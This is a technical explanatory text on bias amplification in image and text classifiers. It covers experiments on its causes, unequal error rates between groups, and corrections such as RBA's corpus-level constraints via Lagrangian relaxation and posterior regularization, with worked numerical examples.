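In their inverted-image experiments, Hall and colleagues could vary one suspected cause at a time. The group is whether an image is inverted, and the task is to predict whether its label is positive or negative. They inverted positive images at a rate of 0.5 − ε and negative images at a rate of 0.5 + ε, where ε is between 0 and 0.5 and sets the skew. With ε at 0.3, for example, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. They repeated most experiments 20 times, with a new random division of the classes each time, and measured amplification from group to task in the top predictions.

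Amplification generally grew with the strength of the skew until the skew was close to its maximum. With pictures of clothing, amplification fell to zero when inversion determined the label completely, because a perfect correlation cannot be exaggerated. With CIFAR-100, a harder collection of small photographs, it became negative at that point. Hall and colleagues suggest that the network sometimes failed to detect the inversion. A separate network trained only to detect inversion was right 96% of the time on these photographs and 100% on the clothing.

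Very small and very large networks amplified the bias more than those in between, whether the researchers changed the number of layers, the width of the layers or the penalty on large weights. The researchers suggest that small networks do this because they can extract only simple features, and inversion is one of the simplest. They suggest that large networks can recognise both the object and the inversion, and use the inversion to become more confident in their answers, which training rewards.

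Hall and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects amplification by training networks on between 10% and 100% of the CIFAR-100 training images, with the number of weight updates held constant. Accuracy rose steadily with more data, but amplification first rose and then fell. The fall agrees with the finding of Leino and colleagues that more data corrects the weights on weak features. The low amplification with very little data does not directly fit that finding. Hall and colleagues suggest that a network with few examples learns accidental patterns instead of the real correlation, and so cannot exaggerate it.

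Hall and colleagues found only a weak relation between amplification and overconfidence, which they measured as the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Both increased with size among large networks, but among small ones, amplification fell as overconfidence rose. As the training data shrank, overconfidence kept rising, while amplification rose and then fell. If overconfidence were the main cause of amplification, the two should rise and fall together, so these results are evidence against the simplest version of the conjecture by Jia and colleagues. They are not a direct test of it, because Hall and colleagues counted top predictions and the conjecture concerns the posterior distribution.

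Amplification was strongest early in training. In 50 networks trained with ε at 0.3, accuracy quickly became high for images that followed the correlation, such as negative images that were inverted. For images that went against it, accuracy started very low and rose slowly. The networks seem to have first learned to look for inversion, which reduced error fastest, and only later to recognise the objects. Amplification declined as they learned to recognise the objects, then increased slightly near the end of training, after the researchers had reduced the size of the training steps.

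Hall and colleagues then swapped the two roles, so that the network predicted whether an image was inverted and the object in it served as the group. The task was now easier to recognise than the group, and early in training the networks weakened the correlation instead of exaggerating it. This suggested that amplification depends on whether the task or the group is easier to recognise.

To test that directly, they blended pairs of photographs. One photograph in each pair determined the task label (for example, an airplane) and the other determined the group (for example, a bird). The blended image was

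I = η × group image + (1 − η) × task image

With η at 0 only the task image was visible, and with η at 1 only the group image was. Changing η therefore changed how easy the task and group were to recognise, but not how strongly they were correlated. When the group image was faint, the networks' predictions showed a weaker correlation than the training data. Amplification began to rise once η passed 0.5 and became positive at higher values.

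Simple arithmetic can reproduce both ends of this result. Suppose 80% of the images in one group are positive. If a network's only input is the group, its best estimate is an 80% probability of positive for every image, so it will label all of them positive when it picks the more likely label. A network that has no information about the group but classifies both positive and negative images with 90% accuracy will label 74% of them positive (90% of the 80% that are positive, plus 10% of the 20% that are negative). Its mistakes weaken the correlation because they are unrelated to the group.

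The roles are reversed in the cooking example, where the model identifies the activity and exaggerates the share of women among the people doing it. By the same reasoning, amplification should be greatest where the activity is obvious and the person's gender is hard to see. This fits Wang and Russakovsky's masking experiment, in which hiding the person increased object-to-gender amplification.

These experiments are limited because they used small images, tasks with only two labels, and artificial groups. Hall and colleagues also measured only top predictions, so they cannot tell how much of each effect came from wrong probabilities. In the arithmetic above, the network given only the group has perfectly calibrated probabilities and still amplifies by 20 points.

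### Unequal error rates

Whatever its cause, amplification produces errors that affect some groups more than others. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied such errors in *Bias in Bios*. They collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations, removed the first sentence of each, which states the occupation, and trained models to predict the occupation from the rest. For each occupation, they compared the true positive rates of men and women, meaning the percentage of each gender in that occupation whom the model classified correctly.

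One model recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, so their share of the correctly identified surgeons was

(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 11.6%

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that if a gender is in the minority in an occupation and has the lower true positive rate, its share of the correct predictions is smaller than its share of the occupation. This condition was common in their data. Across occupations, the correlation between the share of women and women's advantage in true positive rate was between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the type of model. It was still between 0.71 and 0.74 after the researchers deleted first names and words such as "she" and "his" from the biographies. The remaining text carried information about gender, since a separate model could guess the person's gender from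 it about two times in three.

The 11.6% is women's share of the correct predictions, not of everyone the model labels a surgeon, so it is not bias amplification as the 2017 measure defines it. False positives could offset the difference. Out of 1,000 surgeons, the model would correctly identify about 80 women and 606 men. If it also mislabelled 24 women from other professions as surgeons, and no men, women would again make up 14.6% of the people it called surgeons, but their true positive rate would be no better.

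A full account must therefore include both types of error, as the one in *BRIDGE the Gap* does. For short answers in a science test, the growth in the gap between the top-score rates of other students (NE) and English learners (EL) equals

(FP_NE − FP_EL) + (FN_EL − FN_NE)

FP is the percentage of a group's answers that the model wrongly raises to the top score, and FN is the percentage that it wrongly lowers from the top score. Suppose that 10% of English learners' answers and 30% of other students' answers deserve the top score. If FP is 1% for English learners and 4% for other students, and FN is 3% for both groups, the model gives the top score to 8% of English learners' answers and 31% of other students' answers. The gap grows from 20 points to 23, entirely because of the difference in FP.

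*BRIDGE the Gap* attributes the unequal errors to a shortage of top-scoring answers by English learners, which made up less than 1% of the data. Training minimises the average error over all answers, so each group influences the model in proportion to its size. The model may therefore learn to associate the top score with the way other students write, and give lower scores to English learners who express the same knowledge differently.

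To imitate a small dataset, the researchers trained a language model to score answers to five test questions using only 1% of the available training answers. They repeated the training ten times for each question. Amplification was small, averaging 1.2 points and ranging from 0.7 to 1.6, but it was statistically significant for every question.

The study then added 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners to each training set. Amplification fell for four of the five questions, and the average dropped from 1.2 points to 0.9. Adding 20 copies of answers already in the training set left the average almost unchanged. This somewhat supports the idea that the model needed more varied examples, not just more of them. However, the results varied widely between training runs, and the study does not report the four error rates separately, so it does not show which errors caused the amplification.

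### A theory about a different quantity

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, offer the most detailed mathematical account, but they use the term for something else. They compare two differences in test error between groups. The first comes from a single model trained on everyone, and the second from separate models trained on each group. They speak of amplification when the first difference is larger than the second, so that

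amplification = (error gap with one shared model) / (error gap with separate models) > 1

This definition does not use label rates. The model in an earlier example mistakes 17 of 33 men for women and 17 of 67 women for men, so it predicts the correct share of women. But its error rates differ widely, at 52% for men and 25% for women.

The theory covers ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the features to a numerical outcome and penalises large weights. To study the effect of model size, Subramonian and colleagues also analyse a version that first passes the features through a layer of random weights, a simplified model of a neural network. They derive the expected error for each group when the numbers of features, parameters and training examples are all very large.

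According to the theory, a shared model can widen the gap in error between the two groups even if they are equally large and the data contains no misleading correlation. The effect can be especially strong when the number of features is close to the number of examples and the model has many parameters. Weakening the penalty or training for longer generally increases the amplification in models with more parameters than training examples, but in models with fewer, it generally makes the shared model's gap smaller than that of the separate models.

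An experiment with coloured digits shows how much this definition differs from the one based on label rates. Subramonian and colleagues corrupted 5% of the training labels for red digits and 25% for green digits. A separate network for green digits learned poorly from its noisy labels, so the gap in error between the separate networks was large. A single network for both colours could apply what it had learned from the red digits to the green ones, and its gap was small. Under this definition, the single network reduced bias, although the experiment involved no correlation between colour and label for a model to exaggerate.

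Like Hall and colleagues' work, the theory implies that model size, training time and the penalty on weights all matter, and that the best setting may lie between the extremes. However, it cannot explain the cooking result, because it describes ridge regression, which outputs a number and is never forced to choose between labels.

### Separating forced choice from wrong probabilities

When the true labels are known, three figures can separate the two sources of exaggeration: a label's true share, the average probability the model gives it, and its share of the top predictions. The difference between the first two comes from wrong probabilities, and the difference between the last two comes from forcing the model to choose a single label.

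Dong and colleagues made this comparison in North Carolina, where many voters state their own race when they register. The vendor's labels counted 28.2% fewer African-American voters than had identified themselves as such, a shortfall of more than 400,000 people. Adding up the probabilities gave a count that was 16.3% too low. Forced choice accounted for the remaining 11.9 percentage points, or about two fifths of the total. Its part was larger in the imSitu model of Jia and colleagues, where about two thirds of the amplification appeared only when the model had to choose. (That comparison uses the training rate in place of the true share in the test images.)

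In the hiring example and in Leino and colleagues' formula, the probabilities are correct, so forced choice causes all of the amplification. Excess weight on weak features and a shortage of examples from one group make the probabilities themselves wrong. Better training or more data can reduce these errors and may also improve accuracy. Amplification from forced choice is harder to remove. When Dong and colleagues repeated their analysis with a public model whose probabilities were approximately calibrated for white and African-American voters, its top predictions still undercounted voters of colour.

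Overconfidence is hard to classify as either wrong probabilities or forced choice. Doubling the scores for the 100 cooking images raised the average probability to 71% but left the top predictions at 80%. The comparison would attribute 4 of the 13 points to wrong probabilities and 9 to forced choice. But restoring the original, calibrated probabilities would not change any labels, so all 13 points would remain. The split shows the stage at which amplification appears, but it can overstate how much correcting the probabilities would reduce the skew in the final labels.

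## How do corpus-level constraints pull predictions back to the training rates?

Zhao and colleagues call their method RBA, for Reducing Bias Amplification. It leaves the trained model unchanged and alters only the last step, in which scores become labels. Normally, the model picks the best label for each image separately. RBA instead looks for the labels with the highest total score over the whole test set that also keep the men's share of the people doing each activity close to the training rate. This requirement is a corpus-level constraint because it applies to the ratio of women to men across the labels for many images, not to any single image's label.

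Jia and colleagues later imposed nearly the same constraints on the model's probabilities instead of its predicted labels. Both methods add a fixed amount to the same scores, but the earlier one calculates that amount from the predicted labels and the later one from the probabilities.

### Turning the ratio into a sum

The score of a complete label y for an image i is

f(y, i) = s(v, i) + Σ s(v, r, i)

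where v is the activity and the sum runs over the roles and the nouns that fill them, such as "woman as agent". This is the addition that gave the person at the stove 2.00 for "woman cooking" and 1.78 for "man cooking". When two labels differ only in gender, the difference between their scores is the logarithm of the odds between them. An image with a 60% probability of "woman" and a 40% probability of "man" has a difference of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

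Let M be the number of images that the model labels "man cooking" and W the number that it labels "woman cooking". If b\* is the men's training rate and γ is the margin, the constraint is

b\* − γ ≤ M / (M + W) ≤ b\* + γ

For cooking, b\* is 0.33 and γ is 0.05, so men must make up between 28% and 38% of the predicted cooks. Every other verb has a constraint of the same form with its own training rate.

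A ratio is awkward to work with, because the effect of relabelling one image depends on all the other labels. Multiplying both inequalities by M + W and moving everything to one side removes the difficulty:

- Upper limit on men: (1 − b\* − γ) × M − (b\* + γ) × W ≤ 0
- Lower limit on men: (b\* − γ) × W − (1 − b\* + γ) × M ≤ 0

For cooking, these become 0.62M − 0.38W ≤ 0 and 0.28W − 0.72M ≤ 0. Each image contributes a fixed amount to each sum. In the second constraint, a predicted female cook adds 0.28, a predicted male cook subtracts 0.72, and an image with another verb adds nothing. With 80 women and 20 men, the sum is 22.4 − 14.4 = 8, so the labels break the constraint. With 72 women and 28 men, the sum is zero, so they satisfy it.

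The two limits apply whether a model exaggerates or understates the skew in the training data. For imSitu verbs whose predicted skew was smaller than the training skew by more than the margin, the constraint requires a larger share of the majority gender. RBA therefore pulls predictions back to the training rates in both cases, and reduces amplification only where the model had exaggerated the skew.

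### A price for breaking the constraint

The constraints make the labels of all the test images depend on one another, since relabelling one cook can remove the need to relabel another. Zhao and colleagues note that a general-purpose solver could treat the task as an integer linear program, a problem with whole-number unknowns and linear conditions, but that the size of a test set makes this difficult. They instead use Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces the constraints with penalties for violating them. Rush and Collins (2014), in *A Tutorial on Dual Decomposition and Lagrangian Relaxation for Inference*, trace the technique to a 1971 algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

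For cooking, the new quantity to maximise, called the Lagrangian, is

L = Σ f(y, i) − λ × (0.28W − 0.72M) − μ × (0.62M − 0.38W)

The sum runs over all images. The multipliers λ and μ penalize violations of the lower and upper limits, respectively, and neither can be negative. Each verb has its own pair, so the 212 imSitu verbs need 424 multipliers.

Because M and W are counts of images, the multiplier terms in L can be divided among the images. Labelling an image "man cooking" adds 0.72λ − 0.62μ to its score, and labelling it "woman cooking" adds 0.38μ − 0.28λ. All other labels keep their scores. Once the multipliers are fixed, no term in L involves more than one image, so the best labels for the whole test set are the best labels for each image under the adjusted scores. The original prediction algorithm can find them. Zhao and colleagues present this as a practical advantage, because a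 developer can add RBA to an existing model without writing a new algorithm. The neural network needs to process each image only once, since its scores don't change between passes.

Subtracting the two adjustments gives the change in the score of "man cooking" relative to "woman cooking":

(0.72λ − 0.62μ) − (0.38μ − 0.28λ) = λ − μ

The same result holds for every training rate and margin, because the coefficients in each constraint always differ by 1. The shift doesn't depend on the image, so a clear photograph of a woman's face and a blurred figure seen from behind receive the same one. It is equivalent to changing the constant that the model learned for each pair of gender and verb.

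For images whose predicted verb stays the same, the shift moves the cut-off between "woman" and "man". Without a correction, the model predicts "woman" when that label's probability exceeds 50%. With a shift of 0.8 towards men, it predicts "woman" only when the odds exceed e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1, which is a probability of 69%.

The shift can also change the verb. If λ is 0.3 and μ is zero, "man cooking" gains 0.22 and "woman cooking" loses 0.08, while labels with "washing" stay the same as long as that verb's own multipliers are zero. Three images show what can happen:

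| Image | Top prediction before | Runner-up before | Top prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at the stove | woman cooking (2.00) | man cooking (1.78) | man cooking (2.00 against 1.92) |
| Woman at a sink | woman cooking (2.00) | woman washing (1.95) | woman washing (1.95 against 1.92) |
| Man at a sink | man washing (2.00) | man cooking (1.90) | man cooking (2.12 against 2.00) |

All three changes raise the men's share of the predicted cooks, but only the first changes a predicted gender. The other two change a predicted activity, moving a woman out of the cooking predictions or a man into them. RBA makes whichever change lowers the score least, so a constraint on gender can introduce or correct errors in recognising activities.

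In MS-COCO, an image has one gender label but may contain several objects, and the corrections for all its objects add up. Zhao and colleagues' model exaggerated the links between men and keyboards and between women and forks. If an image contains both a keyboard and a fork, the two corrections push the gender label in opposite directions.

A developer can also fix the group label and let the multipliers change only the task label. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019) applied RBA to small photographs of ten kinds of object. In the training set, 95% of the photographs of each kind were in one format, either colour or greyscale. A model can tell colour from greyscale perfectly, so the researchers supplied that information and let RBA change only the predicted object. They also set the target to an even split between colour and greyscale instead of the training rate. The algebra is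 the same for any target because the user chooses the value of b\*.

### Searching for the multipliers

RBA finds the multipliers by trial and correction:

1. Set every multiplier to zero.
2. Label every image using the adjusted scores.
3. Calculate the left-hand side of every constraint from the new labels.
4. Add 0.1 times that amount to the constraint's multiplier, and replace any negative result with zero.
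5. Return to step 2, unless the labels satisfy all the constraints or the loop has completed 100 passes.

A constraint's Lagrange multiplier rises when the constraint is violated, because the left-hand side is then positive. When the left-hand side is negative, the multiplier falls until it reaches zero.

The 100 cooking images from the discussion of forced choice show how this can fail. The model gives "woman" a probability of 0.9 for 50 of them, 0.6 for 30 and 0.2 for 20, and its top predictions are 80 women and 20 men. Assuming that every image keeps the verb "cooking", the loop proceeds as follows:

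| Pass | λ | μ | Women | Men | 0.28W − 0.72M | 0.62M − 0.38W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 8 | −18 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 50 | 50 | −22 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 80 | 20 | 8 | −18 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 50 | 50 | −22 | 12 |

After the first pass there are too few men, so λ rises to 0.8. This exceeds 0.41, the difference between the scores for "woman" and "man" in the 30 ambiguous images, so all 30 switch to "man" at once. Now there are too many men, so the loop removes the penalty for too few men and adds one for too many. All 30 images return to "woman", and the fourth pass repeats the second. The women's share alternates between 80% and 50% until the loop reaches its limit of 100 passes and happens to stop at 50%. That is 17 points below the training rate, while the uncorrected predictions were 13 points above it.

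Smaller steps would not help, because no multiplier gives 67% or any share within the margin. A shift towards men of less than 0.41 leaves 80 images labelled as women, and a shift between 0.41 and 2.20 leaves 50. Beyond 2.20, the labels on the 50 clearest images of women also change, leaving none labelled as women.

Relabelling 13 of the 30 ambiguous images as "man" would give exactly 67% women, and relabelling 8 would be enough to reach 72%, the edge of the margin. An exact solver could pick any 8, but RBA can't relabel only some of the 30 because it labels each image from its adjusted scores, and images with identical scores receive identical labels.

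Rush and Collins distinguish between the multipliers converging and the labels meeting the constraints, since the first does not guarantee the second. The multipliers converge to their best values if the step sizes shrink towards zero but add up to infinity, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In the example, λ would then settle at 0.41, where the two labels for the ambiguous images are tied, but the labels still would not meet the constraints. RBA keeps its step size at 0.1, so even the convergence of the multipliers is not guaranteed.

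Real images rarely have identical scores and usually cross the cut-off one at a time, so the difficulty comes from verbs with few images. If a model labels seven images with a verb, the men's share can be 3/7 (43%) or 4/7 (57%), but nothing in between. If the verb's training rate is 50% and the margin is 5 points, the share must fall between 45% and 55%, which is impossible with seven images. Changing that number means moving images to or from other verbs, which alters the shares for those verbs too.

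Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that satisfying every constraint is hard in practice. They also found that RBA worked poorly on verbs whose training skew was weak, and suggest that the bias in those cases lies in the images' visual features, where an adjustment that ignores the image is less effective. By comparison, Rush and Collins describe a system that used the technique to make a parser and a part-of-speech tagger agree on each sentence, and it found an exact solution for more than 99% of sentences. Its constraints linked labels within a single sentence, while RBA's link thousands of images.

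Even when the loop satisfies all the constraints, its labels may not have the highest possible score. Rush and Collins prove that they do if the constraints are equalities. RBA's constraints are inequalities, so the proof also requires every constraint with a positive multiplier to hold with equality. Suppose the multiplier λ is positive and the women's share drops to 65% when 72% would have been enough. The labels are within the margin, but RBA has relabelled seven more images than it needed to. The loss of total score is at most λ times the slack, the amount by which the constraint is below its limit. Here that is λ × (0.72 × 35 − 0.28 × 65), or 7λ.

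### Constraints on probabilities

Posterior regularization replaces a model's posterior distribution with the closest distribution that satisfies the constraints. *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) presents the framework as a way to train models when labelled examples are scarce. A preliminary version appeared in 2007. The paper's running example is a program that learns to tag words as nouns, verbs and so on. Its developers know that every sentence should contain at least one verb, but a simple tagger looks only at neighbouring words. To follow the rule exactly, it would have to track at every word whether a verb had already occurred.

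Ganchev and colleagues keep the tagger simple and apply the rule to its probabilities. They require the expected number of verbs in each sentence, which is the sum of its words' "verb" probabilities, to be at least 1. Training alternates between adjusting the probabilities to satisfy this condition and updating the model to fit the adjusted probabilities. They also tried making the adjustment at prediction time, which tended to improve results when the constraints made sense for the new data. Jia and colleagues make this kind of adjustment only at prediction time, without changing the trained model's parameters.

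*Target Language-Aware Constrained Inference for Cross-lingual Dependency Parsing* (Meng, Peng and Chang, 2019) was an intermediate step. It applied a program trained to analyse English sentences to 19 other languages. English usually puts a preposition before its noun, whereas Hindi puts the equivalent word after it, so the program made systematic errors. The researchers set corpus-level constraints on how often one type of word should come before another, with target ratios based on a reference work on the world's languages. Enforcing these constraints with Lagrangian relaxation improved the results for 15 of the languages, and enforcing them with posterior regularization improved the results for 17.

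Those constraints gave the program information about word order that it could not get from English. The training rates used to reduce bias amplification come from data the model has already learned from, so there is less reason to expect them to improve accuracy.

Meng and colleagues also simplified the Lagrangian method. They used one multiplier per ratio instead of two, aimed for the exact target, and stopped as soon as every ratio was within its margin. This speeds up the search, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. Their steps shrink over time and depend on the difference between the ratios. RBA's steps depend on counts, so the multipliers for a verb with many images move further in each pass.

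### The feasible set and its features

Posterior regularization first defines the feasible set, the set of all distributions that satisfy the constraints. Let q be a possible replacement for the model's distribution p. For each verb, let M and W now be the total probabilities that q gives to men and women doing that activity, summed over all the test images. The feasible set contains every q for which M / (M + W) is within γ of b\* for every verb.

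The mathematics requires each constraint to be the expected value of some function of the labels. The rearrangement used for RBA supplies these functions. In the upper limit on men,

(1 − b\* − γ) × M − (b\* + γ) × W ≤ 0

the left-hand side is what results from giving every "man" label a value of 1 − b\* − γ and every "woman" label a value of −(b\* + γ), and then adding up the values weighted by their probabilities. The lower limit leads to a second function in the same way. The two feature functions for a verb, u for the upper limit and ℓ for the lower, are therefore:

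| Label of an image | u | ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| A man doing the activity | 1 − b\* − γ | −(1 − b\* + γ) |
| A woman doing the activity | −(b\* + γ) | b\* − γ |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

A distribution is feasible if the expected total of each function over the test set is zero or less. Ganchev and colleagues note that the method is useful only if at least one feasible distribution exists, and their framework can allow small violations when the constraints might conflict. The imSitu constraints can all be satisfied at once by dividing each image's probability for "cooking" so that 33% goes to a man and 67% to a woman, and doing the same for every other verb at its own rate. RBA has no guarantee that its constraints can all be satisfied, because it constrains top predictions, which cannot be divided this way.

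### The closest distribution

Most feasible distributions would be useless. The one just described ignores what the pictures show, since it gives every cook a 67% probability of being a woman. Posterior regularization therefore selects the feasible distribution that changes the model's probabilities least, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y))

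The sum runs over all possible labels y. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The divergence produced by a given change in probability depends on the starting probability. Lowering the probability of "woman" from 0.9 to 0.8 gives a divergence of 0.044, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 gives 0.020. The closest feasible distribution therefore changes predictions more for images the model is unsure about.

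To find the minimum for one verb, add the two constraints to the divergence with multipliers λ and μ, and add the condition that the probabilities total 1 with a third multiplier, ν. Setting the derivative with respect to q(y) to zero gives

ln q(y) − ln p(y) + 1 + λ × ℓ(y) + μ × u(y) + ν = 0

and solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p(y) × exp(−λ × ℓ(y) − μ × u(y)) / Z(λ, μ)

where exp means e raised to the power in brackets. Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible labels, and dividing by it makes the probabilities total 1. With more verbs, each one adds its own two terms to the exponent.

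Only the multipliers remain unknown. Substituting this solution back into the expression leaves −ln Z(λ, μ), and the correct multipliers are the non-negative values that maximize it. This maximization, called the dual problem, has only two unknowns per verb. Solving the original problem directly would mean finding a probability for every possible labelling, and 100 images with two possible genders have more than 10³⁰ of them. Ganchev and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution is unique whenever a feasible one exists.

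The slope of −ln Z with respect to λ equals the expected total of ℓ, which is how much the probabilities violate the lower limit. Gradient ascent therefore raises λ when there is too little probability on men and lowers it when there is more than the limit requires. RBA follows the same rule in step 4 of its loop, but uses counts of top predictions instead of summed probabilities.

Each feature function is a sum over images, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so the solution splits into a separate calculation for each image. With the cooking numbers, the model's probability of "man cooking" is multiplied by exp(0.72λ − 0.62μ) and that of "woman cooking" by exp(0.38μ − 0.28λ), before rescaling so that the image's probabilities total 1. These exponents are also the amounts that RBA adds to the scores. For every cooking image, the odds of "man" against "woman" are multiplied by exp(λ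 − μ). The original prediction algorithm can again pick the top label.

Jia and colleagues calculated the multipliers with a target margin of 0.001 but judged the results against the usual margin of 0.05. The stricter target leaves room for errors in the calculation. They updated the multipliers after every batch of 39 images and went through the test set ten times, with a step size that started at 0.1 and shrank slightly after each batch. A batch of 39 contains few images of any one verb, so each update is imprecise, and the method relies on the errors averaging out over many batches.

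### Correct rates with the same labels

Posterior regularization does not change the predictions for the 100 cooking images in the table above. The probabilities of "woman" already average 67%, so the model's distribution satisfies the constraints and both multipliers stay at zero. "Woman" is still the top prediction for 80% of the images.

Suppose a second model looks at the same images and overstates the probability of "woman" in each group:

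| Images | Women among them | Model's probability of "woman" | After the correction | Top prediction, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 (90%) | 0.95 | 0.92 | woman |
| 30 | 18 (60%) | 0.70 | 0.59 | woman |
| 20 | 4 (20%) | 0.25 | 0.17 | man |
| All 100 | 67 | 0.735 on average | 0.67 on average | 80 women, 20 men |

The model's probabilities now amplify the skew by 6.5 points. Posterior regularization removes this amplification by multiplying the odds of "woman" by about 0.61 for every image, which corresponds to λ = 0.49. In the second row, for example, the odds fall from 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33 to 1.42, a probability of 0.59. Minimizing the KL divergence moves the middle group by 11 points and the first group by only 3.

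The average probability of "woman" is now correct, but no predicted label has changed. The 30 ambiguous images would become "man" only if the factor fell below 0.43, at which point the average would be only 62%. A factor of 0.61 changes the top prediction only for images that started with a probability of "woman" between 50% and 62%. This example has no such images, but a real test set usually does, so correcting the distribution can also reduce amplification in the top predictions. Jia and colleagues observed a partial reduction.

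The correction does not make the probabilities calibrated in the older sense either, because it applies one factor to all images, which can fix the average without fixing each group. After the correction, the probability is 0.92 for a group in which 90% of the images show women and 0.17 for a group in which 20% do.

The scores in the middle group differ by 0.85 in this second model, so RBA needs a larger shift, but the 30 images would still change together and the women's share would still jump from 80% to 50%. RBA therefore changes either too many of these images' labels or none, while the other method corrects the probabilities and leaves the labels as they are.

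### What the methods need

Both methods need a large batch of test inputs before they can correct any prediction, because they adjust rates calculated over the whole batch. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* lists this as a drawback of RBA, along with the computation needed for repeated optimisation. A service that must label each photograph as it arrives therefore can't use the standard procedure. A developer could save the multipliers from an earlier batch and apply them to new images one at a time, but the new predictions might not meet the constraints.

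Zhao and colleagues say that the batch must be large enough to estimate the rates, and they use the whole test set. The roughly 60,000 imSitu images amount to about 280 per verb, and if a fifth of them are test images, as in the full dataset, a typical verb has 57 test images. If women make up 67% of cooks in general, about two in five random samples of 57 cooking images will have a share of women outside the constraint's range of 62% to 72%, so even a model that made no mistakes would often break the constraint. With 400 images, this would happen about 3% of the time.

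The model must also predict the group label. A system that lists the objects in a picture without saying whether a man or a woman is present has no M or W to add up and no gender-object scores for a multiplier to shift. Its outputs can still reveal gender, as the leakage experiments showed, but these constraints cannot correct that kind of skew.

Neither method uses the true labels of the test images, so both assume that the test data resemble the training data. If they don't, the correction can introduce errors. Suppose a batch of 100 cooking images shows 50 women and 50 men, and a model labels all of them correctly. Women make up 67% of cooks in the training data, so the constraint requires at least 62 of the 100 labels to be "woman". If every image keeps its verb, at least 12 of the men must be labeled as women to meet the constraint.

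## How much amplification do the constraints remove, and do simpler corrections do better?

On test images, RBA removed 40.5% of the mean amplification for imSitu and 47.5% for MS-COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues report these figures before and after the correction:

| | Mean amplification | Violated constraints | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu, development set | 0.050 → 0.024 | 154 → 107 | 24.07% → 23.97% |
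| imSitu, test set | 0.042 → 0.025 | 149 → 102 | 24.14% → 24.01% |
| MS-COCO, development set | 0.032 → 0.022 | 40 → 24 | 45.27% → 45.19% |
| MS-COCO, test set | 0.040 → 0.021 | 38 → 16 | 45.40% → 45.38% |

A verb or object violates its constraint if its predicted rate is more than 0.05 from its training rate. Accuracy on imSitu is how often the model predicts both the right verb and the right noun for a role. Accuracy on MS-COCO is mean average precision, the average over all objects of a score that is higher when images containing the object rank above images without it.

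On the development sets, RBA removed 52% of the amplification for imSitu and 31% for MS-COCO. On the test sets the order was reversed, with 40.5% removed for imSitu and 47.5% for MS-COCO, so the test-set difference between the two tasks probably means little.

### Constraints that stayed violated

After the correction, 102 of the 212 verbs and 16 of the 66 objects in the test sets still violated their constraints. For example, the constraint for cooking required men to make up at least 28% of the predicted cooks, but RBA raised their share only from 16% to 20%.

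Mean amplification is a poor guide to whether RBA met its goal, because the uncorrected means of 0.042 and 0.040 were already below the 0.05 margin. The number of violated constraints is more informative, and it fell by about a third for imSitu and by more than half for MS-COCO.

Some constraints remained violated in all four runs, so the search for multipliers must have used all 100 passes each time. Zhao and colleagues suspect that visual features affect weakly skewed verbs in ways that a uniform shift cannot fully correct.

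Another likely reason is that imSitu has few test images per verb. MS-COCO has fewer labels, and one image can count towards several of them, which may be why a larger proportion of its constraints could be satisfied.

### Accurate probabilities, skewed labels

Posterior regularization came much closer to meeting its constraints, which apply to probabilities instead of labels. Jia and colleagues tested it on imSitu:

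| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean amplification in the probabilities | 0.032 | −0.005 |
| Violated constraints in the probabilities | 109 | 5 |
| Mean amplification in the top predictions | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Accuracy | 23.2% | 23.1% |

The negative figure means that, on average, the probabilities now slightly understate the training skew. The top predictions improved much less and kept about 70% of their amplification.

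The amplification in the top predictions minus the amplification in the probabilities is the part that appears only when the model has to choose a label. This part was 0.065 before the correction and 0.072 after it. Jia and colleagues likewise conclude that having to make a hard prediction amplifies bias. The correction removed 0.037 from the probabilities and 0.030 from the top predictions, so most of the improvement carried over to the labels. For this model, correcting the probabilities removes just under a third of the amplification that users would see, and removing the rest would require a different rule for choosing labels.

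These results do not show whether RBA or posterior regularization works better, because neither paper reports both methods on the same model. Amplification in the top predictions was 0.025 after RBA and 0.067 after posterior regularization, but Jia and colleagues applied posterior regularization to a model that initially had more than twice the amplification of the one Zhao and colleagues corrected with RBA, and was about one percentage point less accurate. Even after posterior regularization, its top predictions amplified bias more than the uncorrected predictions in the 2017 paper. RBA removed a larger proportion of the amplification in the top predictions (40.5% against 30.9%), while posterior regularization removed more in absolute terms (0.030 against 0.017).

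### One threshold for gender

A much simpler correction nearly eliminated the mean amplification on MS-COCO. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the images in the predictions Zhao and colleagues had released, although only 71.2% showed men. They raised the score an image needed to be labeled "man" until the model predicted men at the right overall rate. This reduced mean amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, while RBA reduced it to 0.021.

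To set such a threshold, a developer finds the proportion p of men in the training data, ranks N validation images by their score for "man", and picks the score that gives the top p × N images the label. The threshold is a single number chosen in advance and works on one image at a time, whereas RBA needs 132 multipliers and a large batch of test images.

Simple arithmetic suggests why one number could do so much. Zhao and colleagues found that 86.6% of the MS-COCO objects, or 57 of the 66, appear mostly with men. Suppose the model overstates the men's share by 4.4 points for every object. This raises the majority's share for 57 objects and lowers it for the other 9, so the mean amplification is

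(57 − 9) / 66 × 4.4 = 3.2 points

That is most of the 4.0 points the model showed. Much of the measured amplification on MS-COCO may therefore have come from a general tendency to predict men too often, rather than from exaggerated links between men and particular objects.

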